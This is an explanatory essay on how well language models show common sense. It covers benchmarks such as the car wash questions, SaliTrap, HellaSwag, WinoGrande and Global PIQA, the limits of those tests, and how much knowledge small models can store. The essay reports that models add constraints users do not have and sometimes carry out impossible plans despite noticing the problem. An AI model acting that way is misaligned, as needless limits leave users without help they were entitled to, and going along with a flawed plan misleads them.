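| | pA | pR | S | pA, presence only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 | 0.96 |
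| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.843 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.826 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 | 1.00 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.795 | 0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.714 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.653 | 0.60 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.637 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 | 0.47 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 | 0.28 |
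| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 | |

Only DeepSeek V4 Pro scored above the human raters, and the difference is well within the margin of error. The human score is also somewhat too high, because the researchers used the same ratings to decide which pairs to keep. The best models come close to people on these questions, but several others fall well short.

All ten models applied nonexistent constraints more often than they missed real ones. The car wash question became famous for the opposite error, in which models missed a real constraint. The models may have learned to prefer the cautious option, or to expect a catch in questions that sound like riddles. The tests took place in July 2026, five months after the car wash question spread, so some models may have been trained on discussions of it. A model that adds requirements the user doesn't have is also misjudging the situation, even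 if the result, such as an unnecessary drive to buy a gift card, does little harm. Ordinary accuracy scores don't show this kind of error.

A model can make the same mistake when it grades answers. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 mark some of the responses and told it which constraint each pair was about. In cases where the constraint no longer applied, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong. When they gave it only the question, the correct answer and the response, it made no mistakes.

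The car wash failure persisted. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got every presence question right, but GPT-5.4 got more than half wrong. Across the ten models, only 46 per cent of answers were "drive" when the question was whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car.

Another version of the questions adds a clause stating what the user left out, for example that the couch is far too heavy to carry. With that clause, every model picked the right action at least 95 per cent of the time. The models can therefore reason from the relevant fact when it is in the question, but they are less reliable at supplying it themselves.

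Instructions did little to help. Li and colleagues told four models to think step by step, to list the conditions for reaching the goal, or to break the goal into steps. Only one of the 12 combinations of model and instruction clearly raised selectivity, by 0.04. A further instruction, to imagine that the most prominent object or place in the question was missing, lowered DeepSeek R1's selectivity from 0.84 to 0.53 because the model began to apply constraints almost regardless of whether they were present.

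This casts some doubt on Jo's result, since breaking the goal into steps is similar to writing down the task. But Li and colleagues didn't try these instructions on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Jo didn't try the exercise on a question where walking was right. Jo's result could therefore reflect a real improvement for that model, a general push towards answering "drive", or both.

### Requests that can't be carried out

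*SaliTrap*, a test by researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and ByteDance, contains 1,145 requests for help with something impossible, each with numbers that invite a calculation (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026, *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*). In one, a worker has to carry 300 kilograms of sand in an open funnel, and the user asks how many trips it will take and what they will cost. In another, a student plans to start studying the day after tomorrow to raise their score on an exam whose results came out the day before yesterday. A model passes if it points out the problem and doesn't carry on as if the plan could work.

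The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap in 54.8 per cent of cases, and eight of the 12 were below 30 per cent. Wu and colleagues selected requests that models got wrong, so these figures don't measure how often models fail in everyday use. They had Claude Opus 4.7 rewrite each request to hide the problem better, tried the new versions on four strong models, and kept those that produced failures. Some of the rewritten requests are stranger than anything a person is likely to ask, such as one about an expedition through a magnetic field two kilometres in radius and as strong as a hospital scanner's.

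The selection also makes it hard to compare models, because the researchers chose the requests using four of the 12 models they tested. Still, the contrast with the paired questions is large. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the highest selectivity of any model on the paired questions, but it avoided only 14 per cent of these traps. A hidden constraint is much easier to notice when choosing between two short options than when answering a long request for a budget and a schedule.

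Wu and colleagues tested whether the models lacked the knowledge or failed to use it. They took responses in which a model had noticed the problem but helped with the plan anyway, and asked the same model about the fact on its own, such as whether an open funnel can hold sand. The four models tested this way answered 90 to 97 per cent of these questions correctly.

This is weaker evidence than it seems. The models had already shown that they knew the fact by noticing the problem the first time. The researchers didn't ask about the bare facts in cases where a model had raised no objection, and those are the cases where it might not have known them. When a model notices the problem but does the calculation anyway, as GLM-5.1 did in 44 per cent of all cases, it may be deferring too much to the user rather than lacking common sense.

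In a second experiment, Wu and colleagues told two models to check, before answering, whether the tools and conditions in the request met the basic requirements of the task.

| Model | Avoided the trap | After the instruction | Raised no objection | After the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 25.9% | 57.4% | 27.1% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 13.4% | 42.5% | 43.0% | 5.0% |

After the instruction, both models objected to nearly every request, including most of those they had previously accepted without comment. They must already have had much of the relevant knowledge. But every request in the test is impossible, so a model that objected to everything would get full marks. The test has no matching set of possible requests, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from better judgement and how much from a greater tendency to object.

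### What is left of each claim

The evidence is against the claim that models lack the knowledge, at least for facts that a question can put into words. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got the car wash question wrong every time without help, but it usually corrected itself after one reply and usually got the question right when it wrote down the task first. Neither would be likely if it had never learned that a car has to be at the car wash. Text evidently conveys many facts that people seldom state.

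Browning and LeCun could answer that these are all verbal facts, while their claim was about know-how. A text-only test can't show whether models have know-how. The best evidence for their view is probably that models do much worse than people on everyday questions about images and video clips, although most of that gap may come from missed visual details.

The claim that models have the knowledge but don't apply it is closer to the evidence, but "don't reason" is too strong. DeepSeek V4 Pro changed its answer correctly in 88 of the 100 pairs, which it couldn't have done by always picking the cautious option or always following the obvious cue. The evidence supports a weaker claim, that models apply their knowledge unreliably. Whether a model uses a fact depends on how near the car wash is, how long the instructions are, and whether the user asks for a choice or a calculation. These things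 shouldn't matter, and users can't easily tell when they will.

Proponents of the scaling view reply that reliability is improving too. The models in these studies date from July 2026 or earlier. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September, reportedly score about as well as people on SimpleBench. But SimpleBench doesn't pair its trick questions with ordinary ones, so a model could score well on it and still see a catch where there isn't one, as all ten models did on the paired questions.

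## Do the tests measure common sense?

People cite benchmark scores whether they attribute common sense to scale, want to teach it to small models, or think small specialised models are enough. These scores are evidence of common sense only if the questions have right answers, finding those answers takes common sense, and the answers weren't in the model's training data. The most popular tests fall short on each count. People also often disagree about what is obvious, and better questions wouldn't solve that problem.

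### Faulty questions

In HellaSwag, a model has to pick what comes next. One of the wrong endings is advice to improve a car seat's colour by using "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats". A model can reject this without knowing anything about cars. The wrong endings come from OpenAI's first GPT model, released in 2018, which often wrote nonsense.

In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to label faults in all 10,042 questions that researchers normally use. The model found language errors in 31 per cent of the opening texts and 24 per cent of the correct endings. In 69 per cent of questions, at least one wrong ending had a language error, and in 85 per cent, at least one wrong ending was nonsense regardless of the opening text.

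The 85 per cent figure is shaky. Two people labelled a sample of 100 questions for comparison, and they agreed on whether a question had a nonsensical ending only 40 per cent of the time. They agreed much more often about language errors.

A question gets easier when its wrong endings contain faults and harder when its right ending does. Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, scored 62 per cent overall but 52 per cent on questions whose right ending contained a language error, so its score depends partly on how it handles such errors.

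Gemini's answer also differed from the official one in 1.1 per cent of questions, and it labelled 8 per cent as having more than one good answer. If those labels are roughly right, someone who always chose sensibly would lose about one point to wrong answer keys and another four by choosing a good ending that wasn't the official one. They would score about 95 per cent, as both people and GPT-4 did. A score above that would be little evidence of better common sense.

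### Clues that give the answer away

DeepMind's Gopher got 57 per cent on HellaSwag without seeing the opening text of the questions. Chizhov and colleagues ran a similar test on ten other models and found that, on average, 68 per cent of choices stayed the same when they removed the opening text. All ten models chose the right answer without it on 18 per cent of the questions. If they had been guessing independently, all ten would have been right on about one question in a million.

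A model may keep its choice when the opening text is removed because the text and the endings both point to the same answer, so the researchers go a little too far in concluding that the opening text plays no decisive role in most of the test. The opening text still raised the accuracy of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 from 62 to 84 per cent. The result also depends on the scoring method. OLMo 2, another model of that size, kept 74 per cent of its choices when testers compared the probabilities of the endings, but only 50 per cent when they showed it all four and asked it to pick one.

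WinoGrande's designers, who included Choi, tried to remove such clues. *WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of a question they filtered out. In it, a monkey loves playing with the balls but ignores the blocks "because he found them exciting", and the model has to decide whether "them" means the balls or the blocks.

The answer is the balls, and replacing "exciting" with "dull" changes it to the blocks. A program can get both versions right by matching positive words with positive and negative with negative, since "exciting" goes with the toys the monkey loved and "dull" with the ones it ignored. Levesque's pairing doesn't prevent this because it only catches programs that ignore the word that changes.

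Paid online workers wrote the questions, and people who write many questions tend to repeat the same patterns without noticing. A model trained on thousands of these questions can learn those patterns, so the designers needed a way to detect the ones that show up only across the whole collection.

They started with 53,000 questions that other workers had checked. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, on 6,000 of these and then discarded them. RoBERTa turned each of the other 47,000 into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents the text. The filter, AfLite, then repeats these steps:

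1. Draw 10,000 questions at random and train a simple classifier to predict from the embedding alone whether the first or the second option is right.
2. Test the classifier on the remaining questions.
3. Do this 64 times with different random draws.
4. Score each question by the share of these predictions that were correct.
5. Remove up to 500 of the highest-scoring questions, as long as they score at least 0.75.

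In the first round, each question gets about 50 predictions. A question with 45 correct predictions scores 0.9 and may be removed. The classifiers are linear, which means they only multiply each number in the embedding by a fixed weight and add up the results. If most of them get a question right, it probably contains a pattern that many other questions share. The filter stops when it finds fewer than 500 questions to remove, or when no more than 10,000 remain. It kept 12,282, and the designers took the test questions from these. They released most of the questions it had removed as extra training material.

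AfLite can only find patterns that show up in RoBERTa's embeddings, and *Back to Square One* (2021) notes that it is unclear how free of clues the remaining questions are. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, found obvious clues in some of them. In one question, a doctor diagnoses Justin with bipolar disorder and Robert with anxiety, and the model must say which of them "had terrible nerves recently". The words "anxiety" and "nerves" often appear together. The filter also often removed one question of a pair and kept the other. By their count, 56 per cent of the remaining questions have no partner, so they lack the protection of pairing.

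WinoGrande passes the check that HellaSwag fails. The 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 scored 59 per cent with the sentence and 50 per cent, the same as guessing, without it. But a name like Justin or Robert doesn't hint at the answer on its own. The clues about nerves and exciting toys are in the sentence, which the check removes, so it can't detect them.

### Test questions in the training data

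A model may also have seen the question before. In the best-known Winograd schema, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too large (or, in the other version, too small), and the model has to work out what "it" refers to. Kocijan and colleagues point out that articles about AI have cited this example hundreds of times. Many of those articles presumably explain the answer, so a model trained on web text could repeat the answer from memory.

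Collections of test questions also overlap. One popular set of language tests includes training questions that largely repeat the standard 273 Winograd sentences, and another collection of training questions contains six near-copies of them. Researchers who train a model on either collection and test it on the Winograd sentences are partly measuring memory unless they remove the duplicates.

To try to prevent this, WinoGrande and HellaSwag keep the answers to their final test questions private. As a result, according to *WinoWhat* (2025), researchers often report WinoGrande scores on a separate set of 1,267 questions with public answers. They also often report HellaSwag scores on questions with public answers. Keeping answers private therefore protects few of the scores that people cite.

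Outsiders can't measure how much seeing test questions in training helps models whose training data is secret. It is unlikely to account for all of their success, since DeepMind removed documents that overlapped with the tests before training Gopher, which still scored 71 per cent on WinoGrande. Chizhov and colleagues also argue that memorization isn't the main reason models can answer HellaSwag questions without the opening text. Models trained on public data can do so too, and when the opening text is removed, models often repeat their wrong choices as well as their right ones.

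They also argue that the results don't depend on how closely a question resembles one in HellaSwag's own training set. This argument is weaker, because it doesn't show whether a model had seen the question itself.

### Why solving the Winograd schemas settled little

At a competition in 2016, the best of six programs got 58 per cent on a set of pronoun problems similar to Winograd's. By the end of 2019, a fine-tuned model had reached 90 per cent on the 273 schemas, about the same as people score. GPT-3 later scored 88 per cent without fine-tuning.

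Vid Kocijan and colleagues conclude that models beat the Winograd Schema Challenge without acquiring reliable common sense. Two of those colleagues, Davis and Leora Morgenstern, helped create the challenge, so they are criticising their own work, although Davis and another co-author, Marcus, are also prominent sceptics of language models. Kocijan built the first system that did much better than chance on the full set while he was a graduate student.

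Their main explanation is that they had assumed machines would have to resolve pronouns the way people seem to, by using everyday knowledge. Language models can sometimes rely on word associations instead. In one schema, a tree crashes through the roof of a house, and "it" has to be repaired. People often write about repairing roofs and rarely about repairing trees. But only about 14 per cent of the sentences have such an obvious association, so these associations can't account for a score of 90 per cent.

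Kocijan and colleagues also cite experiments from *Back to Square One*, in which models' scores dropped significantly after researchers tightened the scoring and changed the training to remove shortcuts. Those experiments used models fine-tuned for the task, so they don't explain GPT-3's result.

The schemas also cover only a small part of common sense. Only one involves what someone thinks about another person's beliefs, and hardly any involve crafts or farming. A model only has to choose between two answers, without justifying its choice. Some researchers had suggested requiring explanations, but the organisers saw no clear way to grade them. When other researchers later gave models a choice of explanations, models that had resolved the pronoun correctly often picked the wrong explanation. That evidence is several years old, and newer models may do better.

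A similar thing happened with SWAG, a test from 2018. People scored 88 per cent and the best models less than 60, until a new model called BERT reached 86. SWAG's designers replaced it with the harder HellaSwag, and the *HellaSwag* paper (2019) argued that benchmarks have to keep changing as models improve.

Someone who holds the scaling view can reply that models have since done well on most of the replacement tests too. A general improvement explains this more simply than a separate trick for each test. But nearly all the tests consist of short questions with a few fixed answers, so the same kinds of clue can work on several of them.

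Kocijan and colleagues doubt that any large set of short questions of a single type can test common sense adequately. They suggest having models answer open questions about a long document or carry out a new task from verbal instructions. Such tests would be harder to grade. Short tests remain useful for finding weaknesses, because a program that gets only half of 100 schemas right almost certainly lacks an ability that people have. A high score is much weaker evidence that a program has that ability.

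### Measuring agreement instead of correctness

In one Winograd schema, Bob paid for Charlie's college education, but now Charlie acts as though it never happened and is very ungrateful. Kocijan and colleagues note that the schema might not work so well in a country where college is nearly free. The right answer depends partly on what a community takes for granted, and most benchmarks are designed as if that were the same for everyone.

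Tuan Dung Nguyen, Duncan Watts and Mark Whiting used a survey instead of official answers in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*. They took 4,407 statements from sources such as news stories, political emails, books of sayings and ATOMIC, the collection that Choi's group used to train COMET. They recruited 2,046 people online and asked each of them, for 50 statements, whether they agreed and whether they thought most other people would.

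About 23 people rated each statement, and the view that at least half of them held counted as the majority view. A respondent's *consensus* score, c, is the share of statements on which their own opinion matches the majority's. Their *awareness* score, a, is the share on which they correctly predict the majority. *Commonsensicality* is the geometric mean of the two:

commonsensicality = √(c × a).

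Someone who shares the majority view on 80 per cent of statements and predicts it on 85 per cent scores √(0.80 × 0.85), or about 0.82.

Twelve of 21 people agreed with the saying "Eighty percent of success is showing up". Claude 3 Opus disagreed but predicted that most people would agree, so it lost a point for consensus and gained one for awareness. A weakness of the measure is that this statement counts as much as one that nearly everyone accepts, even though the majority would have reversed if two of those 12 had disagreed.

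The researchers put the same two questions to 35 models, 10 of them proprietary and 25 free to download.

| Model | Parameters | Commonsensicality |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x22B | 141 billion | 82.3% |
| Qwen2-72B | 72 billion | 81.1% |
| GPT-4 (April 2024 version) | not published | 80.6% |
| Flan-T5-XXL | about 11 billion | 80.4% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | not published | 61.6% |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 13 billion | 46.5% |
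| Flan-T5-Small | 80 million | 34.2% |

They then compared each model with each person on the 50 statements that person had rated. The best model, Mixtral-8x22B, beat 64.5 per cent of people, while 25 of the 35 models fell below the human median. People had a small advantage because their own ratings helped determine the majority, but another formula meant to correct for this gave similar results.

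### How a small model can match a larger one

Flan-T5-XXL scored about the same as GPT-4, and Mistral-7B was also competitive with larger proprietary models. But across 23 models from six families, including Flan-T5 and LLaMA-2, a tenfold increase in parameters was associated with an 8.6-point increase in commonsensicality.

Both can be true because the 8.6-point gain applies within a family, and some families score much higher than others at the same size. Suppose that, at 10 billion parameters, a model from one family scores 80 and a model from another scores 65. If the second family gains 8.6 points for each tenfold increase in size, its 100-billion-parameter model will score 73.6, still below the 80 scored by the first family's 10-billion-parameter model.

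The actual differences can be even larger. Flan-T5-XXL and LLaMA-2-13B are almost the same size but score 34 points apart. At 8.6 points per tenfold increase in size, a model would have to be several thousand times larger to make up that difference. The researchers think the amount and quality of training data may explain much of the variation between models of similar size.

The estimate is also uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 3.4 to 13.4 points. It doesn't hold for every family, since the smallest LLaMA-2 model did better than the two larger ones. It leaves out GPT-4 and other models whose developers don't publish model sizes.

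These results fit Choi's argument that good training can make up for a lot of size. They don't show that size is unimportant, because the highest-scoring model had 141 billion parameters and the smallest did very badly.

The study also used each model to simulate a population. If a model gave "yes" a probability of 0.9, the researchers treated this as 90 out of 100 simulated people agreeing. They scored each statement by how close a population came to unanimity and how well its members predicted the majority. "Experience is imperative to run a country" scored 83 per cent among real people but 60 per cent among GPT-3.5's simulated people.

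Across all the statements, the best simulated population correlated at 0.43 with real people. Two randomly chosen halves of the human sample correlated at only 0.60 with each other, so people agree only moderately about which statements are common sense. GPT-4o's correlation with real people was 0.13, lower than the older GPT-3.5's 0.33. Many models give probabilities close to 0 or 1, perhaps because fine-tuning and learning from human preferences reward a single answer. Such a model may predict the majority answer well but not how divided people are.

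Most of the models are old, and GPT-5 is the newest. The people were English-speaking US residents who did paid tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, so the majority opinion in this study is that group's. A model can lose points for rejecting a popular mistake. The statements test beliefs, so the results don't show whether a model would use a fact when planning a trip to the car wash.

### Other languages and cultures

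*Global PIQA* (2025) is a test that more than 350 researchers from over 65 countries wrote by hand. One part has 100 two-choice questions in each of 136 language varieties, on topics such as local food, customs and everyday life. The other part has 103 four-choice questions that are more general, translated from English into 131 varieties.

The latest version includes models from 2026. Some proprietary models average over 90 per cent on both parts, but scores vary widely between languages. On the translated questions, Google's Gemma 4 31B, the best downloadable model in the test, scored 88 per cent in European languages and 61 per cent in Sub-Saharan African languages. Even the best proprietary model scored 68 points lower in its worst language than in its best. The table gives the highest score by any model in some of the harder languages.

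| Language | Translated questions | Local questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ekpeye | 33% | 65% |
| Idoma | 37% | 75% |
| Urhobo | 66% | 89% |
| Lingala | 92% | 72% |
| Plateau Malagasy | 95% | 76% |
| *Guessing* | *25%* | *50%* |

Even the best model did little better than guessing on the questions translated into Ekpeye. The questions are about everyday matters such as the properties of objects, and models answer them well in other languages, so the problem is probably the language.

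In Lingala and Plateau Malagasy, the pattern is the opposite. The best models handle the languages well enough to answer general questions but do worse on local ones. The drop is larger than it looks because the general questions have four options and the local ones only two, which makes guessing easier. If a model guesses at random when it can't answer, a score of 92 per cent on the general questions means it can answer about 89 per cent of them, while 72 per cent on the local questions means it can answer only 44 per cent. Some of the drop may come from harder local questions, since their difficulty varies between languages, and 100 questions are too few for a precise score.

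Even some of the general questions couldn't be translated into every language. The researchers dropped one about whether sugar melts or dissolves, because at least 25 of the language varieties use the same verb for both. They also had to leave two questions about compass directions out of the Ekpeye version, because Ekpeye has no words for north, south, east and west.

Careful writing by native speakers didn't remove the clues either. Chizhov and colleagues found that Gemma 3 scored 85 per cent on the English questions, and 80 per cent when given only the answers. High scores in English may therefore depend a good deal on answers that look sensible without the question.

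The downloadable models had between 300 million and 120 billion parameters. Their scores on the local questions rose steadily with size and began to level off at around 30 to 40 billion. Gemma 4 31B averaged 85 per cent, below the best proprietary models. Their developers don't publish the models' sizes, so the test can't show whether they do better because they are larger or because they learned from more text in these languages.

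## How much common sense fits in a small model?

Test scores don't show whether a small model lacks room for everyday facts or has the facts but reasons too poorly to apply them. If it lacks room, it could look the facts up in a database, but a database would be little help if the problem is weak reasoning.

### Counting facts in bits

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much knowledge a model can store, in bits. A bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options. Choosing one of 200 equally likely cities takes log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits.

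Real facts are hard to count this way because a model can infer many of them from others, and nobody knows how often its training text mentioned each one. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore used a program to generate six-sentence biographies of invented people, with each person's details chosen at random. One might begin "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996." A model can't infer Anya's employer from her birthplace, so a model that gets both right must have stored both.

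| Detail | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 67,200 | 16.04 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.64 |
| University | 300 | 8.23 |
| Subject studied | 100 | 6.64 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.04 |
| Pronoun | 2 | 1.00 |
| Total | | 47.59 |

The biographies also give the city where each person works, but the employer determines the city, so it adds no information. Learning which 10 million of 160 million possible names are in use adds about 4 bits per person, which brings the total for 10 million people to roughly 516 million bits.

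The researchers trained versions of GPT-2 from scratch on these biographies and nothing else, then looked at the probability each model gave to the correct details. A model that is certain of the right birth city has stored all 7.6 bits. One that gives it a probability of 1/4 is still 2 bits short, since −log₂(1/4) = 2, and gets credit for 5.6. Adding up the credit and dividing by the number of parameters gives the model's capacity ratio:

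R = N × (log₂ N₀ − ℓ_name + log₂ S₀ − ℓ_details) / P

N is the number of people, N₀ the number of possible names, S₀ the number of possible combinations of details, and P the number of parameters. The two ℓ terms are the model's average remaining errors, in bits, on a person's name and on their details.

The models had between 1 million and 500 million parameters. The best stored slightly more than 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. When the biographies contained less than about 1.8 bits per parameter, the models learned nearly all of them. It made little difference whether a model was deep and narrow or shallow and wide. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a later estimate of about 3.6 bits, so 2 may be too low.

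A model can store a fact without being able to use it. Allen-Zhu and Li fine-tuned the models on questions about half of the people, and the models could then answer most questions about the other half. This worked because the biographies had stated each fact in many different ways. In earlier experiments, where each person had only one biography in fixed wording, models could recite the biography but answered almost no questions about it. An everyday fact that appears in only one phrasing in the training data might be just as hard for a model to use.

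### Facts that seldom come up

The 2-bit figure applies when the model sees each fact 1,000 times during training. At 100 times, it drops to about 1 bit.

Capacity drops much further when most of the training text is about other things. In one experiment, seven eighths of the text was filler describing 100 million other people, so many that each appeared less than once on average. The models learned almost nothing about these people, but training on the filler interfered with learning the rest. For facts seen 100 times, capacity fell by a factor of up to 20. Repeating those facts more often largely restored it, though it took 1,000 exposures to get within a factor of 1.3 of the level reached with 100 exposures and no filler. Filler that repeatedly described the same 1,000 people did not reduce capacity.

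Another fix was to put a special marker at the start of every useful biography, much as a web address identifies a page from Wikipedia. This reduced the loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2, although nobody had told the model what the marker meant.

Ordinary web text probably resembles the training data in the experiment with the 100 million strangers, since it contains many details that appear only once or twice. A small model trained on such a mixture would have trouble learning everyday facts that people seldom spell out. This gives some support to Choi's proposal. A small model should learn common-sense facts much more easily from a collection that states them plainly, repeats them often and is kept apart from other text than from statements scattered across the web.

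### A rough bound for 3 billion parameters

A model with 3 billion parameters can hold about 6 billion bits, at 2 bits per parameter. The largest collection of common-sense statements that GPT-3 wrote for symbolic knowledge distillation had about 6.5 million entries. Assuming 100 bits per entry, the collection would need 0.65 billion bits, or 11 per cent of the model's capacity. How much fits depends heavily on how the model was trained and stored.

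| Conditions | Bits per parameter | Capacity | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each fact seen 1,000 times | 2 | 6 billion bits | 11% |
| Each fact seen 100 times | 1 | 3 billion bits | 22% |
| Seen 1,000 times, then parameters rounded to 4 bits | 0.7 | 2.1 billion bits | 31% |
| Seen 100 times among mostly useless text | 0.05 | 0.15 billion bits | 433% |

The third row matters for laptops and phones, where people often run models rounded to 4 bits. Rounding to 8 bits caused no loss in these experiments. Allen-Zhu and Li used one rounding method, and they suggest that training a model to account for the rounding would probably preserve more.

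These figures give only a rough bound. The biggest model in the experiments was a sixth of the size assumed here. The 6.5 million statements leave out most of what people know about objects and time. Cyc's 25 million rules, at the same 100 bits each, would take up 42 per cent of the best-case capacity. The model also has to fit vocabulary, grammar and everything else its training text contains into the same space.

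On the other hand, everyday facts may need fewer bits than random biographies do, because one pattern can cover many of them. A model that has learned that wet things can dry at the same time doesn't need separate entries for shirts, trousers and towels, but it has to store Anya's birthplace separately from everyone else's. The biographies were designed to have no patterns, so experiments on them can't measure this saving or show how well a model picks up facts that its training text only implies.

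Obscure knowledge is what fills up a model. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites an estimate that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a public database of facts about people, places and things, would take about a trillion parameters. Allen-Zhu and Li are more optimistic, and estimate that 7 billion parameters could hold the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. Common sense should take up much less space than either, since it is what most people in a community already know. If a 3-billion-parameter model misses that a car must be at the car wash to be washed, a lack of space is therefore unlikely to be the reason. If the model lacks the fact entirely, the more likely reason is that the fact seldom appeared in its training data.

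### A small model that is good at mathematics

VibeThinker-3B is a 3-billion-parameter model from the Chinese social media company Sina Weibo. In *VibeThinker-3B*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined how well a model of that size could reason when its answers are easy to check.

The researchers started from Alibaba's programming model. They first fine-tuned it on solutions written by larger models, keeping several different solutions to each problem. They then fine-tuned it again using only hard problems with solutions at least 5,000 tokens long. Next, they used reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and science, with a program that checked each final answer or ran the code. They gave most weight to problems the model solved about half the time, because it learns little from those it always or never gets right. Finally, they trained the model on its own best solutions and trained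 it further to follow instructions.

The table compares the result with those of other models. AIME is a mathematics competition for American school students, LiveCodeBench and OJBench consist of programming problems, and GPQA Diamond asks graduate-level science questions that are hard to answer even with a search engine. All scores are percentages.

| Model | Parameters | AIME 2026 | LiveCodeBench | OJBench | GPQA Diamond |
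|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VibeThinker-3B | 3 billion | 94.3 | 80.2 | 38.6 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 billion | 84.0 | 62.0 | 23.5 | 76.2 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | 14 billion | 73.6 | 56.8 | 14.4 | 81.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion | 94.2 | 80.8 | 48.4 | 82.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 93.3 | 85.0 | 54.7 | 87.6 |

On AIME, VibeThinker-3B matches models more than 200 times its size. It also matches DeepSeek V3.2 on one of the two programming tests but is well behind on the other. Sina reported these scores itself, but it also tested the model on 32 problems from recent programming contests, and 123 of 128 attempts passed. Those contests took place after training had finished, according to The Decoder's *Sina's open model VibeThinker-3B aims to show reasoning compresses well*, so the model is unlikely to have memorised the answers.

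On GPQA Diamond, it trails the two largest models by 12 and 17 points. Xu and colleagues explain the contrast with their Parametric Compression-Coverage Hypothesis. They argue that checkable reasoning relies on a few reusable procedures, such as searching for a solution, testing it against the conditions and correcting errors, and that these fit in a small number of parameters. Broad knowledge can't be compressed in the same way because it consists of many separate items.

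The effects of extra computation are consistent with this. In one set-up, the model attempts each problem 32 times, picks out five key claims from each attempt and tries to refute them. Each attempt gets a weight equal to the share of its claims that survive, raised to the fifth power. An attempt with four surviving claims therefore has a weight of 0.8⁵, about a third of the weight of one with all five. The model then chooses the answer with the highest total weight. This method removed about half of the remaining errors on AIME but only a tenth of those on GPQA Diamond, since thinking for longer rarely supplies a missing fact.

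The other small models make the hypothesis less convincing. Qwen3.5-4B is only slightly larger than VibeThinker-3B but scores 6 points higher on GPQA Diamond, and a 14-billion-parameter model comes within a point of DeepSeek V3.2. VibeThinker's 1.5-billion-parameter predecessor scored 46.7, and *Tiny Model, Big Logic* (2025) attributed the shortfall to its size. VibeThinker-3B has twice as many parameters and scores 23.5 points higher, but its training also changed. Some of its remaining gap probably comes from starting with a programming model and training it mostly on mathematics and code. GPQA Diamond also requires reasoning, so it doesn't measure stored knowledge alone.

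Inkling Small is small only compared with larger models. It has 276 billion parameters, which would take up 138 gigabytes of memory even at 4 bits each, so its abilities are weak evidence of what a model that fits on a laptop could do.

### Which side common sense falls on

Common sense should take up far less space in a model than graduate science. It involves millions of facts about clothes, doorways, neighbours and so on, but these facts are widely shared and follow many common patterns.

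The reasoning is also short. Getting from "the car has to be washed" to "drive" takes one or two steps, while an AIME problem can take dozens. The hard part of the car wash question is finding the relevant fact, and mathematics problems give a model little practice at that because they usually state all the conditions. The self-checking method has the same limitation because it tests claims the model has written down. If the model has overlooked the car's location, it has written no claim about it to test.

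None of Xu and colleagues' tests measures common sense. VibeThinker-3B scored 93.4 per cent on IFEval, a test of following instructions, but the test uses explicit instructions that a program can check. It would be interesting to test the model on pairs of questions with and without a hidden constraint. In the experiment that varied the distance to the car wash, size poorly predicted which models would recommend driving, which suggests that this skill depends on something other than how much a model can store.

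### Learning from a larger model's reasoning

VibeThinker-3B learned much of its reasoning from larger models' solutions. In *Curriculum Learning-Guided Progressive Distillation in Large Language Models*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tried the same approach with common sense, using student models of 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. A teacher model wrote out its reasoning and answer for each training question, and the students learned to reproduce both.

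One of the tests was StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that don't state the steps needed to answer them. The paper that introduced it takes its title from an example, "Did Aristotle use a laptop?", which requires comparing when Aristotle lived with when laptops appeared. The other test, ARC-Challenge, consists of difficult multiple-choice science questions, usually with four options.

| | StrategyQA, 0.5B student | StrategyQA, 1B student | ARC, 0.5B student | ARC, 1B student |
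|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Guessing* | *about 50%* | *about 50%* | *about 25%* | *about 25%* |
| Before training | 25.3% | 3.9% | 17.1% | 7.7% |
| Smaller teacher | 51.8% | 54.1% | 45.4% | 34.7% |
| Larger teacher | 51.4% | 54.2% | 45.5% | 34.5% |
| Both teachers, easy to hard | 55.5% | 56.3% | 48.8% | 37.4% |

Learning the answer format could account for nearly all of the students' improvement on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions. The 0.5-billion-parameter student roughly doubled its score, but it started at 25 per cent, well below what guessing would achieve. Cao and colleagues explain that the untrained students often reasoned about a question but failed to end with the answer in the required form, which counted as wrong. Training taught them to use that form, and even then they barely beat guessing.

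The ARC results are more encouraging because the trained students end up well above chance. They still don't show how much the students' reasoning improved, since a student might have done nearly as well after learning only how to format its answer. Training another copy of the student on correctly formatted answers without the reasoning would help separate better reasoning from better formatting.

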